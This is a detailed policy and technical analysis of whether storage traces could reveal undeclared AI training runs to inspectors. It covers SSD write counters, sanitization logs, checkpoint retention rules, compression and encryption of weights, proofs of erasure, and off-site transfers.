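Solid-state drives count their own writes, and the lab's logging software can't edit the count. They store data as electric charge in flash memory cells, which survive only a limited number of erase-and-rewrite cycles, so makers sell each drive with a write budget. *Gandalf* (2026), a paper on making flash last longer, gives the formula:

write budget = capacity × drive writes per day × 365 × years

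Drive writes per day is the number of times the owner may fill the whole drive each day. *SARIA* (2026) assumes a common rating of one full write a day for five years. This allows total writes of 1,825 times the drive's capacity, or about 14,000 TB for a 7.68 TB drive.

Microsoft's *NVME_HEALTH_INFO_LOG structure (nvme.h)* describes the health log that an NVMe drive returns on request. One field records how much data the server has written over the drive's life, in units of 512,000 bytes. Another, Percentage Used, gives the drive's estimate of how much of its life has been used, in whole percentage points.

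Many large buyers want drives whose counters resist tampering. Version 2.5 of the Open Compute Project's *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification* requires that Percentage Used never fall and that the server be unable to reset the erase counts. It also requires the health log to survive a complete wipe of the drive. In *OCP Storage Project Update*, Stenfort (2025) listed a newer revision as coming soon, backed by Dell, Google, HPE, Meta and Microsoft. A lab may own drives that don't meet the specification, so an inspector would have to check the drive models.

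To see whether the counters could reveal a training run, suppose the K2-Horizon run wrote its estimated 8.2 petabytes to flash. The K2 Team hasn't published the size of its storage, so the first two rows of this table use the Solar Open cluster's 2,252 TB. The third row is based on an assumed 2,048 GPUs with 7.5 TB of flash each inside their servers.

| Where the saves go | Flash capacity | Times the run fills it | Share of rated life |
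|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage, one copy | 2,252 TB | 3.6 | 0.2% |
| Shared storage, three copies | 2,252 TB | 10.9 | 0.6% |
| Drives inside the GPU servers | 15,360 TB | 0.5 | 0.03% |

Each of these is less than one point of Percentage Used. The real wear is probably smaller still, because the standard endurance test uses random writes, while checkpoints are large sequential writes. *SSDTrain* (2024) reports that drives rated for three full drive writes a day generally tolerate about 2.5 times as many sequential writes as the rating implies.

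The count of data written is far more precise. In the first row, each 7.68 TB drive would have received about 28 TB, and its counter moves in half-megabyte steps. But those 28 TB are hard to separate from everything else written to the drive. If the storage normally receives 0.3 drive writes a day, two years of ordinary use add up to 219 drive writes and the run adds only 3.6, so an inspector who sees only the lifetime total would not notice the run.

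Checkpoint writes are harder to detect on clusters that answer users' requests. *SARIA* estimates the traffic if a server saved every newly computed block of the KV cache. One NVIDIA H200 GPU running the open model MiniMax-M2.5 would write 81 TB a day, so about a hundred of them would write as much in a day as the entire training run. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, fourteen GPUs would be enough. Storage used for ordinary business data receives fewer writes. Maneas, Mahdaviani and colleagues (2022) studied nearly two million drives for *Operational Characteristics of SSDs in Enterprise Storage Systems* and found that they used up their write cycles slowly, so several extra drive writes in a month might stand out there.

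The counters are better suited to auditing the telemetry. In the invented six-month ledger used earlier, the lab wrote 25,000 TB, including 8,200 TB from the hidden run. Suppose the lab's log omits the run and totals only 16,800 TB. The drives would still have received 25,000 TB, multiplied by the number of copies the file system makes. An inspector who reads the counters on every drive at the start and end of the period, and divides the increase by the number of copies, would find 49 percent more data than the log contains. File systems also write data on their own when they rebuild a failed drive or spread files more evenly, but these writes would rarely add up to half of the total.

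For this audit, the inspector needs a reading from before the run, because the counters have no dates. The specification partly makes up for this by requiring an event log with timed snapshots of the health data, but the drive discards the oldest entries when the log fills up. The readings normally pass through the lab's servers, so the inspector should read at least a sample of drives on a separate machine. The inspector also has to track every drive's serial number, because the counters are lost to the audit if the drive leaves the building.

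Write amplification is a smaller complication. A drive must copy any live data out of a block before erasing it, so it writes more to its cells than the server sent. Data centers monitor the ratio of the two amounts and keep it close to 1, according to *FDP* (2026). An inspector can avoid the issue by using the count of data the server sent, which excludes these internal copies.

### What each kind of erasure removes

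*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a widely used guideline from the US standards agency NIST, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to data infeasible for a given level of effort. That wording comes from the public draft of July 2025. The final version followed in September and replaced one from 2014. According to NIST's notice, it leaves most technical detail to other standards.

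The guideline has three levels:

- Clear protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface, for example by overwriting everything the user can reach.
- Purge makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but leaves the drive potentially reusable.
- Destroy does the same and also leaves the drive unusable.

Ordinary deletion does not purge a drive, because it mainly marks a file's space as free. One way to purge an encrypted drive is cryptographic erasure, which removes the key and leaves the remaining data unreadable.

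| Method | File contents | Drive's counters and event log | Telemetry and provider records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | May remain until the system reuses the space | Remain | Remain, usually with an entry for the deletion |
| Overwriting | Mostly gone, but flash may keep remnants | Remain, and the write count rises | Remain |
| Cryptographic erasure | Unreadable | Remain, with an entry for the erasure | Remain |
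| Physical destruction | Gone | Gone | Remain |

Remnants can survive overwriting because a flash drive has more cells than the user can directly access. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which 900 GB is usable. User data may sit anywhere in the 1,024 GB, but the user can directly overwrite only 900 GB.

An inspector will rarely get much from such remnants. Modern flash drives usually return zeros for space the file system has released, so recovering the old contents takes laboratory work. Many drives also encrypt everything they store, so a laboratory that reads their cells directly gets only scrambled data. Large file systems also spread each checkpoint over many drives. A 4.55 TB checkpoint spread over 300 drives would leave about 15 GB on each, mixed with pieces of other files. A recovered fragment might include a header with tensor names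 and shapes, but this is too unlikely to plan an inspection around.

The erasure itself can leave better evidence. The Open Compute Project's specification requires a drive to log the start and completion of each sanitize operation, and a new drive must report that it has never been sanitized. Suppose an inspector finds that 300 drives in one cluster all logged a sanitize operation on the same night. There may be a good reason, such as returning rented equipment. NIST's guideline encourages sanitizing drives before they leave an organization's control and includes a sample certificate for recording the work, so a lab that follows it should be able to produce 300 certificates. If the lab can't, the inspector still doesn't know what was on the drives, but has a date to compare with the chip accounts.

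The specification requires cryptographic erasure to finish within ten seconds, whatever the size of the drive. An inspector therefore can't count on arriving before a site's drives are erased, even if the site gets very little notice.

Destroying a drive removes its contents, counters and event log, but its serial number stays on the maker's shipping list. Labs routinely destroy failed drives, so a few missing ones are weak evidence of undeclared training.

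Cloud customers never handle the drives that store their data. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erasure may be a customer's only workable way to purge that data. Cryptographic erasure doesn't affect the provider's billing records, which remain until the provider deletes them.

### The book datasets OpenAI deleted

No public case concerns deleted checkpoints, but authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have spent years arguing about deleted training data. The district judge's *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) sets out the history. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI turned the books into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, about a year before the first of these lawsuits.

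OpenAI's lawyers disclosed the deletion in a March 2024 letter about which documents the company would hand over. They wrote that it had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and had deleted them because of "non-use." The authors suing OpenAI knew what to ask for because the company's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had listed both datasets by name. An undeclared training run would normally have no such paper.

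OpenAI searched for surviving copies and eventually recovered versions of both datasets, which it gave to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. Checkpoints may be less likely to survive by luck, because a full checkpoint of a large model is many times bigger than the two datasets. The GPT-3 paper gives the datasets as 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, roughly 270 GB of text in total, which is small enough for staff to leave stray copies.

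The dispute then turned to why OpenAI had deleted the datasets. At a deposition in January 2025, an OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision to delete them, and the company refused to say more, citing attorney-client privilege. In June it tried to withdraw the statements about non-use. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the exchange of evidence in the case, ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost the privilege. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, she ordered it to hand over its 2022 messages about the deletion and to let the authors question its in-house lawyers. She noted in the order, quoted by ArcaMax, that OpenAI had described these as the only training datasets it ever deleted.

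Stein set the order aside in February 2026. He held that "non-use" wasn't legal advice, so mentioning it hadn't waived privilege, and that OpenAI hadn't relied on its lawyers' advice as a defence. He also found that Wang had reasonably rejected, for lack of a factual basis, the authors' claim that OpenAI had unlawfully destroyed evidence. The authors therefore got copies of the data but not the lawyers' messages about why OpenAI had deleted the originals.

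The detail that these were the only datasets ever deleted may be the most useful part for an inspector. A lab that deletes old checkpoints every day can explain any missing one as routine, but if it has kept the milestone checkpoints from every run over three years except one, an inspector can ask why, even if no rule required the lab to keep them. OpenAI's lawyers gave a plausible reason for the deletion, but an inspection agreement would have to settle in advance whether a lab may refuse to answer such questions by claiming legal privilege.

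### The legal standard for lost evidence

The rule for electronic evidence in US federal civil cases has changed since the Zubulake decisions on UBS's backup tapes, when carelessness could be enough for an adverse inference. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since 2015, applies only if all of the following are true:

- The party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
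- The party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
- Nobody can restore or replace it from other sources.

If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. It can impose the severe penalties (an adverse inference instruction to the jury, dismissal of the case or a default judgment) only if it finds that the party that lost the information intended to deprive its opponent of it.

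Rotated checkpoints would almost never meet this standard. There is no duty to preserve them before anyone expects a dispute, and a routine setting that deletes older files shows no intent. Even the OpenAI datasets would be a hard case, because the company deleted them before the lawsuits and later recovered versions of them.

An inspection regime could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring developers to preserve checkpoints from the first day of a run. It should still copy the distinction between carelessness and intent. A misconfigured script can delete a month of checkpoints, and treating that as proof of a hidden run would punish developers for an accident.

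### What a retention rule would require

A rule requiring labs to keep their checkpoints would make the traces described above evidence of a breach. If a log recorded the deletion of a 4.55 TB checkpoint, an inspector wouldn't have to prove what the run was for, because deleting the file would break the rule whichever run it came from. Today, such a deletion is housekeeping. The rule wouldn't expose a hidden run by itself, because a lab that hides a run has no reason to keep its files.

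The rule would have to specify which saves to keep, whether they include the optimizer state, and for how long. It should also cover the telemetry, the encryption keys, and the records of wiped or destroyed drives, since deleting those does as much damage as deleting the checkpoints. The cost depends mostly on how many saves the lab must keep. The following figures for K2-Horizon's pretraining compare the cost of cloud storage, assumed to be 2 cents per gigabyte per month, with a computing cost of about $3 million, based on the earlier estimate of 1.5 million GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each.

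| What the lab must keep | Data | Rent per year | Share of computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every save | 8,200 TB | $1,970,000 | 66% |
| Each milestone and the save after it | 820 TB | $197,000 | 7% |
| Milestones as full checkpoints | 410 TB | $98,000 | 3% |
| Milestones as weights only | 68 TB | $16,000 | 0.5% |

Renting storage for every checkpoint would be expensive. A lab could instead buy hard drives for about $250,000, though it would also need servers to run them.

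The second row may be the best value. Re-running the training from a milestone to the next save takes a twentieth of the computing needed to reach the next milestone. That saves around $31,000 per check, so the extra storage pays for itself if the inspector makes more than three checks a year. But these checks cover only 5 percent of the steps.

Registering a 32-byte hash of every 512 MB file would add only about half a gigabyte of storage across all 1,800 saves. The hashes can't replace a deleted checkpoint, though.

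The main obstacle to a retention rule is probably the risk of theft rather than money. A full checkpoint gives a thief everything needed to continue the training. Security teams want fewer copies of unreleased weights, and the rule would force them to guard dozens more per run, for years. The lab could keep the files encrypted and offline and split the key with the inspector, but then losing either half would make the evidence unreadable.

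Privacy law can also favour deletion. In May 2025 the magistrate judge in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). The obligation lasted until that September. Keeping checkpoints raises a milder version of this conflict, because models can memorise personal details from their training text. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their data erased, except where EU or national law obliges a company to keep it. A retention duty in an EU statute could fall under that exception, but a duty that came only from a voluntary agreement or a foreign government probably couldn't.

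Copyright is a complication if the rule covers training data, which inspectors need to re-run training. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) pointed out that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* expected developers to delete such datasets after training, while Wang treated OpenAI's reasons for deletion as possible evidence of willful infringement. Stein's ruling has since removed some of the risk of deleting data. A lab with pirated books in its archive would be reluctant to promise to keep them.

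As of late 2026, no major AI law appears to require developers to keep training checkpoints. The existing duties concern documents and logs:

- The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Developers of general-purpose models have to document the training process, including the computation used, but the Act doesn't tell them to save intermediate weights.
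- California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes developers publish safety frameworks and keep the unredacted version of anything they black out for five years.
- New York's RAISE Act, in the form the legislature passed in 2025, told developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.
- China's rules on labeling AI-generated content require some logs to be kept for at least six months.

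A lab could comply with all of these and still delete every checkpoint except the model it released.

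## What if the files are compressed, encrypted or small?

Even if a retention rule kept every checkpoint on disk, an inspector would still have to notice the files and read them. Compression makes them smaller, encryption makes them unreadable, and some research leaves hardly any files.

### How far do weights compress?

Lossless compression shortens a file by exploiting its patterns and can later restore every bit. Trained weights have few patterns to exploit. A weight in the common 16-bit format has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent (roughly, how large the number is) and seven for its digits. Most weights in a model are similar in size, so the same few exponents recur. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) found that the exponent carries only 2.7 to 3.3 bits of information, while the sign and digits use practically all of their bits.

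That makes about 11 bits out of 16, so a good compressor should shrink the file to roughly 70 percent of its original size. In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, Heilper and Singer (2025) shrank a small 16-bit model to 67 percent. The limit depends little on the particular model. According to *LCT* (2026), random numbers from a bell curve, rounded to the same format, would still need 10.5 bits each.

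Models stored in smaller number formats compress less. Heilper and Singer compressed an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B to 83 percent of its size, but a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 only to 95 percent. Full checkpoints probably compress badly too. Their 32-bit numbers have eight exponent bits and 23 bits of digits. If those digits are as random as the ones in shorter formats, about 27 of the 32 bits remain after compression, or 84 percent. This is an estimate, and the optimizer's averages may compress differently from the weights.

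Successive checkpoints of the same run compress better together than separately. The software compares two saves bit by bit and writes a 0 wherever they agree, and the long stretches of zeros compress well. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2024) tested this on public checkpoints of six models. For BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the differences to about 60 percent of their original size on average. Late in training, when the weights had nearly settled, some blocks of weights shrank to below 10 percent of their original size. The last few digits of each weight change with almost any update, so they stay incompressible until the end of training. By contrast, LZ4, a fast general-purpose compressor, left most of the same data at 89 to 98 percent of its original size.

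Heilper and Singer got somewhat better compression with Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, where the best pair of neighbouring checkpoints shrank to 38 percent of its original size.

The milestones of the large K2-Horizon run would probably compress less well than these ratios suggest. The BLOOM checkpoints were about 18 billion tokens of training apart and the Amber checkpoints about 3.5 billion, but K2-Horizon's milestones are 168 billion tokens apart, so more of each weight will have changed. The K2 Team also kept the learning rate at its peak until the end of pretraining, which gave the weights less chance to settle.

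Keeping only the 16-bit weights, which take up about a sixth of the space of a full checkpoint, saves much more than compression does. The fraction varies in practice. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system whose 16-bit weights take about 225 GB, roughly a quarter of its 923 GB full checkpoint.

| How the lab keeps K2-Horizon's 90 milestones | Terabytes |
|---|---|
| Full checkpoints | 410 |
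| Full checkpoints, compressed (estimated 84 percent) | 345 |
| 16-bit weights | 68 |
| 16-bit weights, each file compressed (67 percent) | 46 |
| 16-bit weights, stored as differences (BLOOM's average, 60 percent) | 41 |
| 16-bit weights, stored as differences (Amber's best, 38 percent) | 26 |

In the earlier ledger example, the 68 TB had about an even chance of raising an alarm when the inspector counted only model files. Compressing them to 41 to 46 TB lowers the chance to about three in ten. Compression therefore matters most when the evidence is already weak, and does much less to hide a lab's full checkpoints.

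Compression can also mislead an inspector about the size of a model. The final weights of the large K2-Horizon model would shrink from 758 GB to about 505 GB, and an inspector who assumed the usual 2 bytes per parameter would calculate 253 billion parameters instead of 379 billion. The lab's declaration should therefore name the compression software and its settings. If the lab stores only the differences between successive checkpoints, a retention rule has to cover the whole chain, because nobody can rebuild the sixtieth milestone without the thirtieth.

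### Software that saves only the changes

Some training software avoids writing a full checkpoint each time. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves a full checkpoint only occasionally and records compressed gradients at every step in between. For large blocks of weights, it keeps only the largest 1 percent of the gradient values. After a crash, it loads the last full checkpoint and replays the recorded steps.

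In a test with a 20-billion-parameter model, conventional checkpointing had filled 1,140 GiB after 100 steps, while TierCheck's use of shared storage normally peaked at 342 GiB. Most of the difference comes from deleting old checkpoints. A full checkpoint of this model takes 228 GiB, so the conventional system had kept five of them. A lab that deleted old checkpoints as it saved new ones would get much of the same benefit without compression.

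The method would not change the milestones in the large K2-Horizon run, since the team keeps those for evaluation. The recorded gradients would take about 23 GB per step (1 percent of the parameters, with two bytes for each value and four for its position). Over 450,000 steps, they would total about 10 petabytes, more than the 8.2 petabytes of full checkpoints that the team probably wrote. An inspector with complete telemetry would therefore see more data than with full checkpoints, spread over many small writes.

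Some layers of a model change faster than others during fine-tuning, so *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up each layer's changes and saves the layer only when the total passes a threshold. While fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,692 steps, it wrote 1.2 TB. Saving everything at every step would have written 180 TB, and an earlier method that saves only differences wrote 19 TB. The recovered model combines layers from different moments, but its final loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by at most 0.54 percent.

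The comparison with 180 TB overstates the saving, because few labs save at every step. The 1.2 TB equals about eleven full checkpoints, or what an ordinary run would write by saving every 150 steps. At that rate K2-Horizon's pretraining would have written almost 14 petabytes, again more than it probably did. But Sun and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and layers may change at a different pace in pretraining. The pattern of writes matters more to an inspector than the volume. Layers reach the disk at irregular times and in varying amounts, so a search like Lockwood's for equal bursts at equal intervals would probably miss such a run.

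Files can shrink most during reinforcement learning, when the lab scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the 16-bit weights of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after each update and found that only about 0.6 percent of the values had changed, because the updates were so small that rounding to 16 bits usually erased them. In the 32-bit copy used for training, more than 99 percent of the values changed.

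Hu and colleagues wanted to send new weights quickly to the machines that generate answers. They sent only the changed values, which made each update 60 to 101 times smaller without any loss. At that rate, an update for the large K2-Horizon model would take 8 to 13 GB instead of 758 GB. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar method that made updates 79 times smaller.

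A lab could use this method to store a whole reinforcement learning run in very little space, but it would also greatly reduce the storage needed to comply with a retention rule. Keeping 1,000 successive versions of the model would take about 8 to 13 TB instead of 758 TB. An inspector could then rebuild the exact 16-bit weights at any update, although re-running the training would still require the 32-bit copy and the optimizer state.

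### Encrypted files

An inspector without the key can see the size of an encrypted checkpoint but not its contents, so they can't read tensor names and shapes or run the ancestry tests. The storage system still records when each file was written and by which machines, so encrypted checkpoints count toward the totals in the ledger and still arrive in regular bursts.

Most encryption won't hinder an inspector who reads files through the lab's own system, because drives and storage systems commonly encrypt everything and decrypt it for any authorised user. Files are harder to inspect if someone encrypted them separately, with a key that the storage system doesn't hold. A lab that stores customers' data may have many such files and may be unable to open them.

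An inspector can at least tell some unreadable files from ordinary weights, because encrypted data looks completely random while uncompressed 16-bit weights have the recurring exponents described above. Bravo and colleagues found that a compressor prepared on one model achieved a similar compression ratio on another model with a compatible design. This suggests that a simple statistical scan could flag unlabelled files as probable weights even if the inspector doesn't know which model they came from. Well-compressed weights look almost as random as encrypted ones, but the lab should be able to supply the software that unpacks them.

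The simplest remedy is for the lab to open the file on an isolated computer, where a program prints only tensor names and shapes, as proposed earlier for backup tapes. The agreement also needs a rule for files that nobody can open. Allowing 0.1 percent of a 40-petabyte system to be unreadable would permit 40 TB of such files, enough for 52 copies of the large K2-Horizon model's final weights. A stricter rule would penalize labs that had only lost a key. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the same problem for files that fail a hash check. Inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether someone cheated or a machine made an error. They will deter nobody if they accept every failure as a malfunction, but they will accuse honest labs if they treat every failure as a violation.

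Hashes that a lab records before any dispute can help, because they commit it to particular contents. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, outlines how this could work for computing jobs. Devices on the network cables record the traffic, and the inspector receives only signed hashes of it, while the lab stores the readable data for as long as needed. The inspector then picks some of the hashes at random, and the lab must load the matching data into a secure environment for checking.

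The same procedure would work for checkpoint files. If the lab encrypts a file before it reaches the recording device, the hash is of the encrypted version. The lab would then give the inspector the readable file and the key, and the inspector would encrypt the file again to check whether the hashes match.

Random checks work well here because an inspector needs to catch only one false file. If the inspector asks for 1 percent of all recorded files and a hidden run wrote 1,800 encrypted checkpoints, the request is practically certain to include at least one of them. If the run wrote only 90 milestones, counted as one file each, the chance is about 60 percent. The lab must also keep every recorded file until the inspector has chosen which to check, which for checkpoints amounts to the expensive retention rule in the previous section.

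Recording devices at the edge of a cluster would also miss checkpoints that stay on storage inside it. Cankaya and colleagues place their devices on the cables between the cluster and the outside world, using passive splitters so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Inspecting storage would require a second set of devices between the GPU servers and the disks. Special chips that certify which code and data produced a model would not remove the problem either. Baker and colleagues list recognising disguised weights and data among the challenges for such hardware.

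### Proving that there is no room for hidden files

An inspector can also check that a disk is completely full of data the inspector knows, which leaves no room for anything else. Computer scientists have developed protocols based on this idea, mostly to clean malware from small connected devices such as sensors. A proof of space shows that a device has set aside a certain amount of storage, and a proof of secure erasure shows that it has overwritten nearly everything.

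Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the device a seed, a short random number.
2. From the seed, the device computes a long series of values called labels with a hash function. Each label depends on earlier ones, in a pattern that the verifier chose in advance.
3. The device stores the labels until they fill its memory, which overwrites whatever was there.
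4. The verifier asks for the label at a random position and times the answer. It repeats this many times.
5. The verifier accepts the proof only if every answer is correct and arrives within the time limit.

A device that secretly kept an old file has no room for some of the labels. It could recompute a missing label from the seed, but the pattern means it must compute a long chain of hashes first, so the answer comes too late. The time limit also stops the device from fetching labels from a distant accomplice who has stored them all.

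If a fraction f of the labels is missing and the verifier asks r questions, a cheating device passes with a probability of about (1 − f)^r. Ten hidden full checkpoints of Solar Open, or 13 TB, would take up 0.6 percent of that cluster's storage, and about 800 questions would expose them with 99 percent probability. A single copy of the 16-bit weights takes up 0.2 TB, and exposing it with the same probability would take about 50,000 questions, which a computer can ask quickly.

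Adapting the protocol to a lab is much harder, because a lab won't wipe its storage. The inspector could instead list and hash all the existing files, fill only the free space with labels, and ask random questions about both. On the Solar Open system, filling the 1,289 TB that were free would take 3.6 hours at 100 GB per second. This check would show that the list of files is complete, but the inspector would still need the keys to read any encrypted files on it.

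The lab would have to fill all its storage at the same time. Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, which describes work on erasure proofs for NVIDIA's GB200 AI servers, explains that an attacker can move the data from one disk to the next if they are filled in turn. A lab with 40 petabytes of free space on one site would need four and a half days to write the labels at the same speed, and no training job could save anything until the inspector had finished. The proof would also be valid only for that moment. It would not show what the disks held a week earlier, and the lab would have room for new files as soon as it deleted the labels.

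The time limit works badly with large storage. A hard drive can need around ten milliseconds to find a random block, so the verifier has to allow at least that long. That is long enough for a signal to travel through optical fibre to a computer 1,000 kilometres away and back, so the inspector would have to unplug the site's outside connections instead, which is the requirement Bursuc and colleagues wanted to relax. A lab's processors are also far faster than a sensor's, so the chains of hashes would have to be much longer.

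Erasure always misses some space. Bursuc and colleagues prove that their protocol erases all but a small proportion of the memory, but even 0.1 percent of the Solar Open system could hold eleven copies of that model's weights. Older protocols guarantee much less, and Bursuc and colleagues describe one whose proof covers only a thirty-second of the memory. Amodo notes that parts of a GB200 system cannot be wiped because they hold drivers and keys. Flash drives also contain spare cells that the server can't reach. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable way to confirm an erasure is to read every physical block, which would take far too much time and money.

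These proofs are therefore unsuitable for routine inspections of a working lab. They are better suited to smaller jobs, such as showing that a set of servers is empty before the inspector uses it to re-run training.

### Small files from large runs

A small file can come from a very large run. *K2-Horizon* includes a 7B model trained on 21.9 trillion tokens. The model has 9.0 billion parameters in total, and its final weights take 18 GB. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the run took about 9 × 10²³ operations, more than 40 percent of the flagship's pretraining, although the flagship's weights are 42 times larger.

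An 18 GB file fits on a phone and would not stand out in any storage total, but the run that produced it was much more visible while it lasted. If the team saved every 250 steps, as it did for the flagship, it wrote about 4,400 full checkpoints of 108 GB each, or 475 TB in total. The milestones would take up 24 TB as full checkpoints or 4 TB as weights only. As with the larger run, telemetry would show far more data than the disks.

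Fine-tuning can leave even less behind. Labs often train a small add-on called an adapter and keep the original model unchanged. A common type of adapter learns two thin matrices for each matrix the lab wants to adjust, and adds their product to the original. If the shorter side of each thin matrix is 16, an adapter for all the attention matrices of the 7B model would have about 15 million parameters and take up 31 MB, roughly one six-hundredth of the model's size. The training state would take up under 200 MB. An inspector could still recognise an adapter by its tensor names and shapes, but would have to look through files of every size to find it.

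### Experiments that keep only a result

The K2 Team's preparations illustrate why small experiments need not leave any weights behind. To decide whether to halve the batch size for their flagship model, the team first trained small models of three widths with two batch sizes and nine learning rates each, for a total of 54 runs. The smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 3 to 5 percent. On separate test data the gain was at most about 1 percent, and one width did slightly worse. The team halved the flagship's batch size based on these measurements.

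Models this narrow probably have less than a billion parameters each, so all 54 sets of final weights would fit into about 100 GB. The team didn't need to keep any of them, because the decision depended on one or two numbers per run. The K2 Team is unusually open, but the 58 training runs in its public logs all belong to the six finished models. The paper describes the small experiments, but the logs leave them out.

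Experiments that only use a finished model produce no new weights. Researchers might compare prompts, or test whether a group of AI agents solves a task better than a single agent. AI agents can increasingly run such experiments themselves. The storage traffic from these experiments would look much like that of an ordinary AI product answering users.

What remains is mostly text:

- Metrics record the loss and other measurements over time. A run of 10,000 steps that logs 100 numbers per step produces about 8 MB. The K2 Team reconstructed the training times of all six models from logs kept with Weights & Biases, a commercial experiment-tracking service, so an inspector could do the same. When an outside company hosts the logs, the lab is not the only one with a copy.
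- Code repositories show when someone changed a training script, and the settings files next to it often state the model's size and the number of steps.
- Agent transcripts can contain the instructions, the commands the agent ran and the results it got.

Transcripts may be the best evidence of automated research, because developers have operational reasons to save them. *Held While Waiting* (2026), which measures the cost of running agents on rented servers, describes a widely used framework, LangGraph, that can save an agent's state after every step, including the full message history. In production the copy usually goes to a remote store, because the agent's process ends between requests and its memory would otherwise be lost. Agent developers also call these saves checkpoints, although they contain no weights, so an inspector who searches logs for that word will find many that have nothing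 to do with training.

Agent transcripts are small but add up. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 5 KB of text. The final history is 1 MB, but the software writes the whole history again at each step, for a total of 100 MB. Ten thousand such sessions would write 1 TB, less than one full checkpoint of Solar Open, so a size comparison would never detect them. To find undeclared experiments among them, the inspector would have to search the text, which exposes far more of the lab's secrets than a list of tensor shapes does. The lab could also delete the transcripts unless a retention rule specifically covered them.

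These experiments matter because they may use a large share of a lab's computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing went to research and development, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for a minority of that. In ByteDance's records, five large jobs used 70 percent of the GPU hours, which might suggest that experiments use a smaller share. But a large job can itself be an experiment, and the records cover 90 days of one company's training. Neither figure shows how much computing goes to experiments that save no weights.

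### Which research limits can storage help to check?

The answer depends on whether breaking the rule would produce large files.

| Rule | What a violation would leave in storage | Value of storage evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No unlicensed training of models above a certain size | Full checkpoints of several terabytes | Good with complete telemetry |
| No long training runs, even of small models | Hundreds of terabytes written, a few gigabytes kept | Fair with telemetry, poor without |
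| No further training of a particular model | Adapters of some megabytes, or updates of about 1 percent of the model's size | Poor, unless the inspector can read individual files |
| A cap on total research computing | Depends entirely on what the researchers chose to save | Very poor; needs chip accounting |
| No automated AI research | Transcripts, code and metrics | Poor, and only by reading text |

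Storage evidence could still constrain research indirectly, because labs can't rely on small experiments for everything. The K2 Team chose its mix of training data by predicting benchmark scores at full scale, because small tests could not reliably identify the best one. It also trained four models of different sizes on the same data, partly to test whether its scaling rules held in production runs. Training at that scale takes weeks and needs regular checkpoints.

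A rule that capped the size of each research run would therefore be easier to check than a ban on a kind of research. Inspectors could look for mid-sized checkpoints that don't match any declared job, and small experiments would remain legal. The cap would have to be high enough that a run above it needs checkpoints to recover from crashes. A lab could still learn a great deal from thousands of permitted runs.

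## What if the data are kept outside the inspected site?

A trillion-parameter model saved as 16-bit weights takes up 2 TB. A single 28 TB hard drive holds fourteen copies, and a 100-gigabit-per-second network link carries one copy in 160 seconds. A full checkpoint of the same model is 12 TB and takes 16 minutes to send. If a hidden run sent its files straight to another site, the inspected site's ledger would balance and its backups would contain nothing from the run, so the inspector would need a record of the data that left the building.

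### Routine transfers between sites

Outgoing checkpoints aren't suspicious in themselves. ByteDance often evaluates its models in remote data centers because the tests run well on older chips, which the company puts wherever it has power and space. Chen and colleagues report that one evaluation of a large multimodal model reads about 2.6 TB over the long-distance network to produce 1.74 TB of merged weights. The extra traffic probably arises because the file system often has to read a large block to fetch a small tensor. An inspector who expected the traffic to equal the size of the merged weights would find an excess unrelated to hidden training.

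If all of ByteDance's evaluations in the month studied had been this large, they would have moved 9.4 petabytes between sites. An average of 208 transfer tasks, including data migration and log collection, competed for the same links. An extra 2 TB copy would be smaller than a single evaluation.

ByteDance has since made these transfers more regular. When a training run starts saving a checkpoint that is due for evaluation, typically every thousand steps, the storage system begins copying it to the evaluation site and keeps the copy there. Regular transfers could help an inspector because they are easier to match with a declared training schedule.

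### Where a copy can go

| Destination | Record that could still show the transfer | Whose cooperation the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| A second site that the lab declared | Traffic records and storage telemetry at both ends | The lab's |
| Rented cloud storage | The provider's usage records and bills | The provider's |
| A site in another country | Outgoing traffic at the first site, and the foreign operator's records | The operator's, and usually the foreign government's |
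| A drive that someone carries out | Door logs, camera footage and the drive inventory | The lab's, and that of whoever guards the doors |

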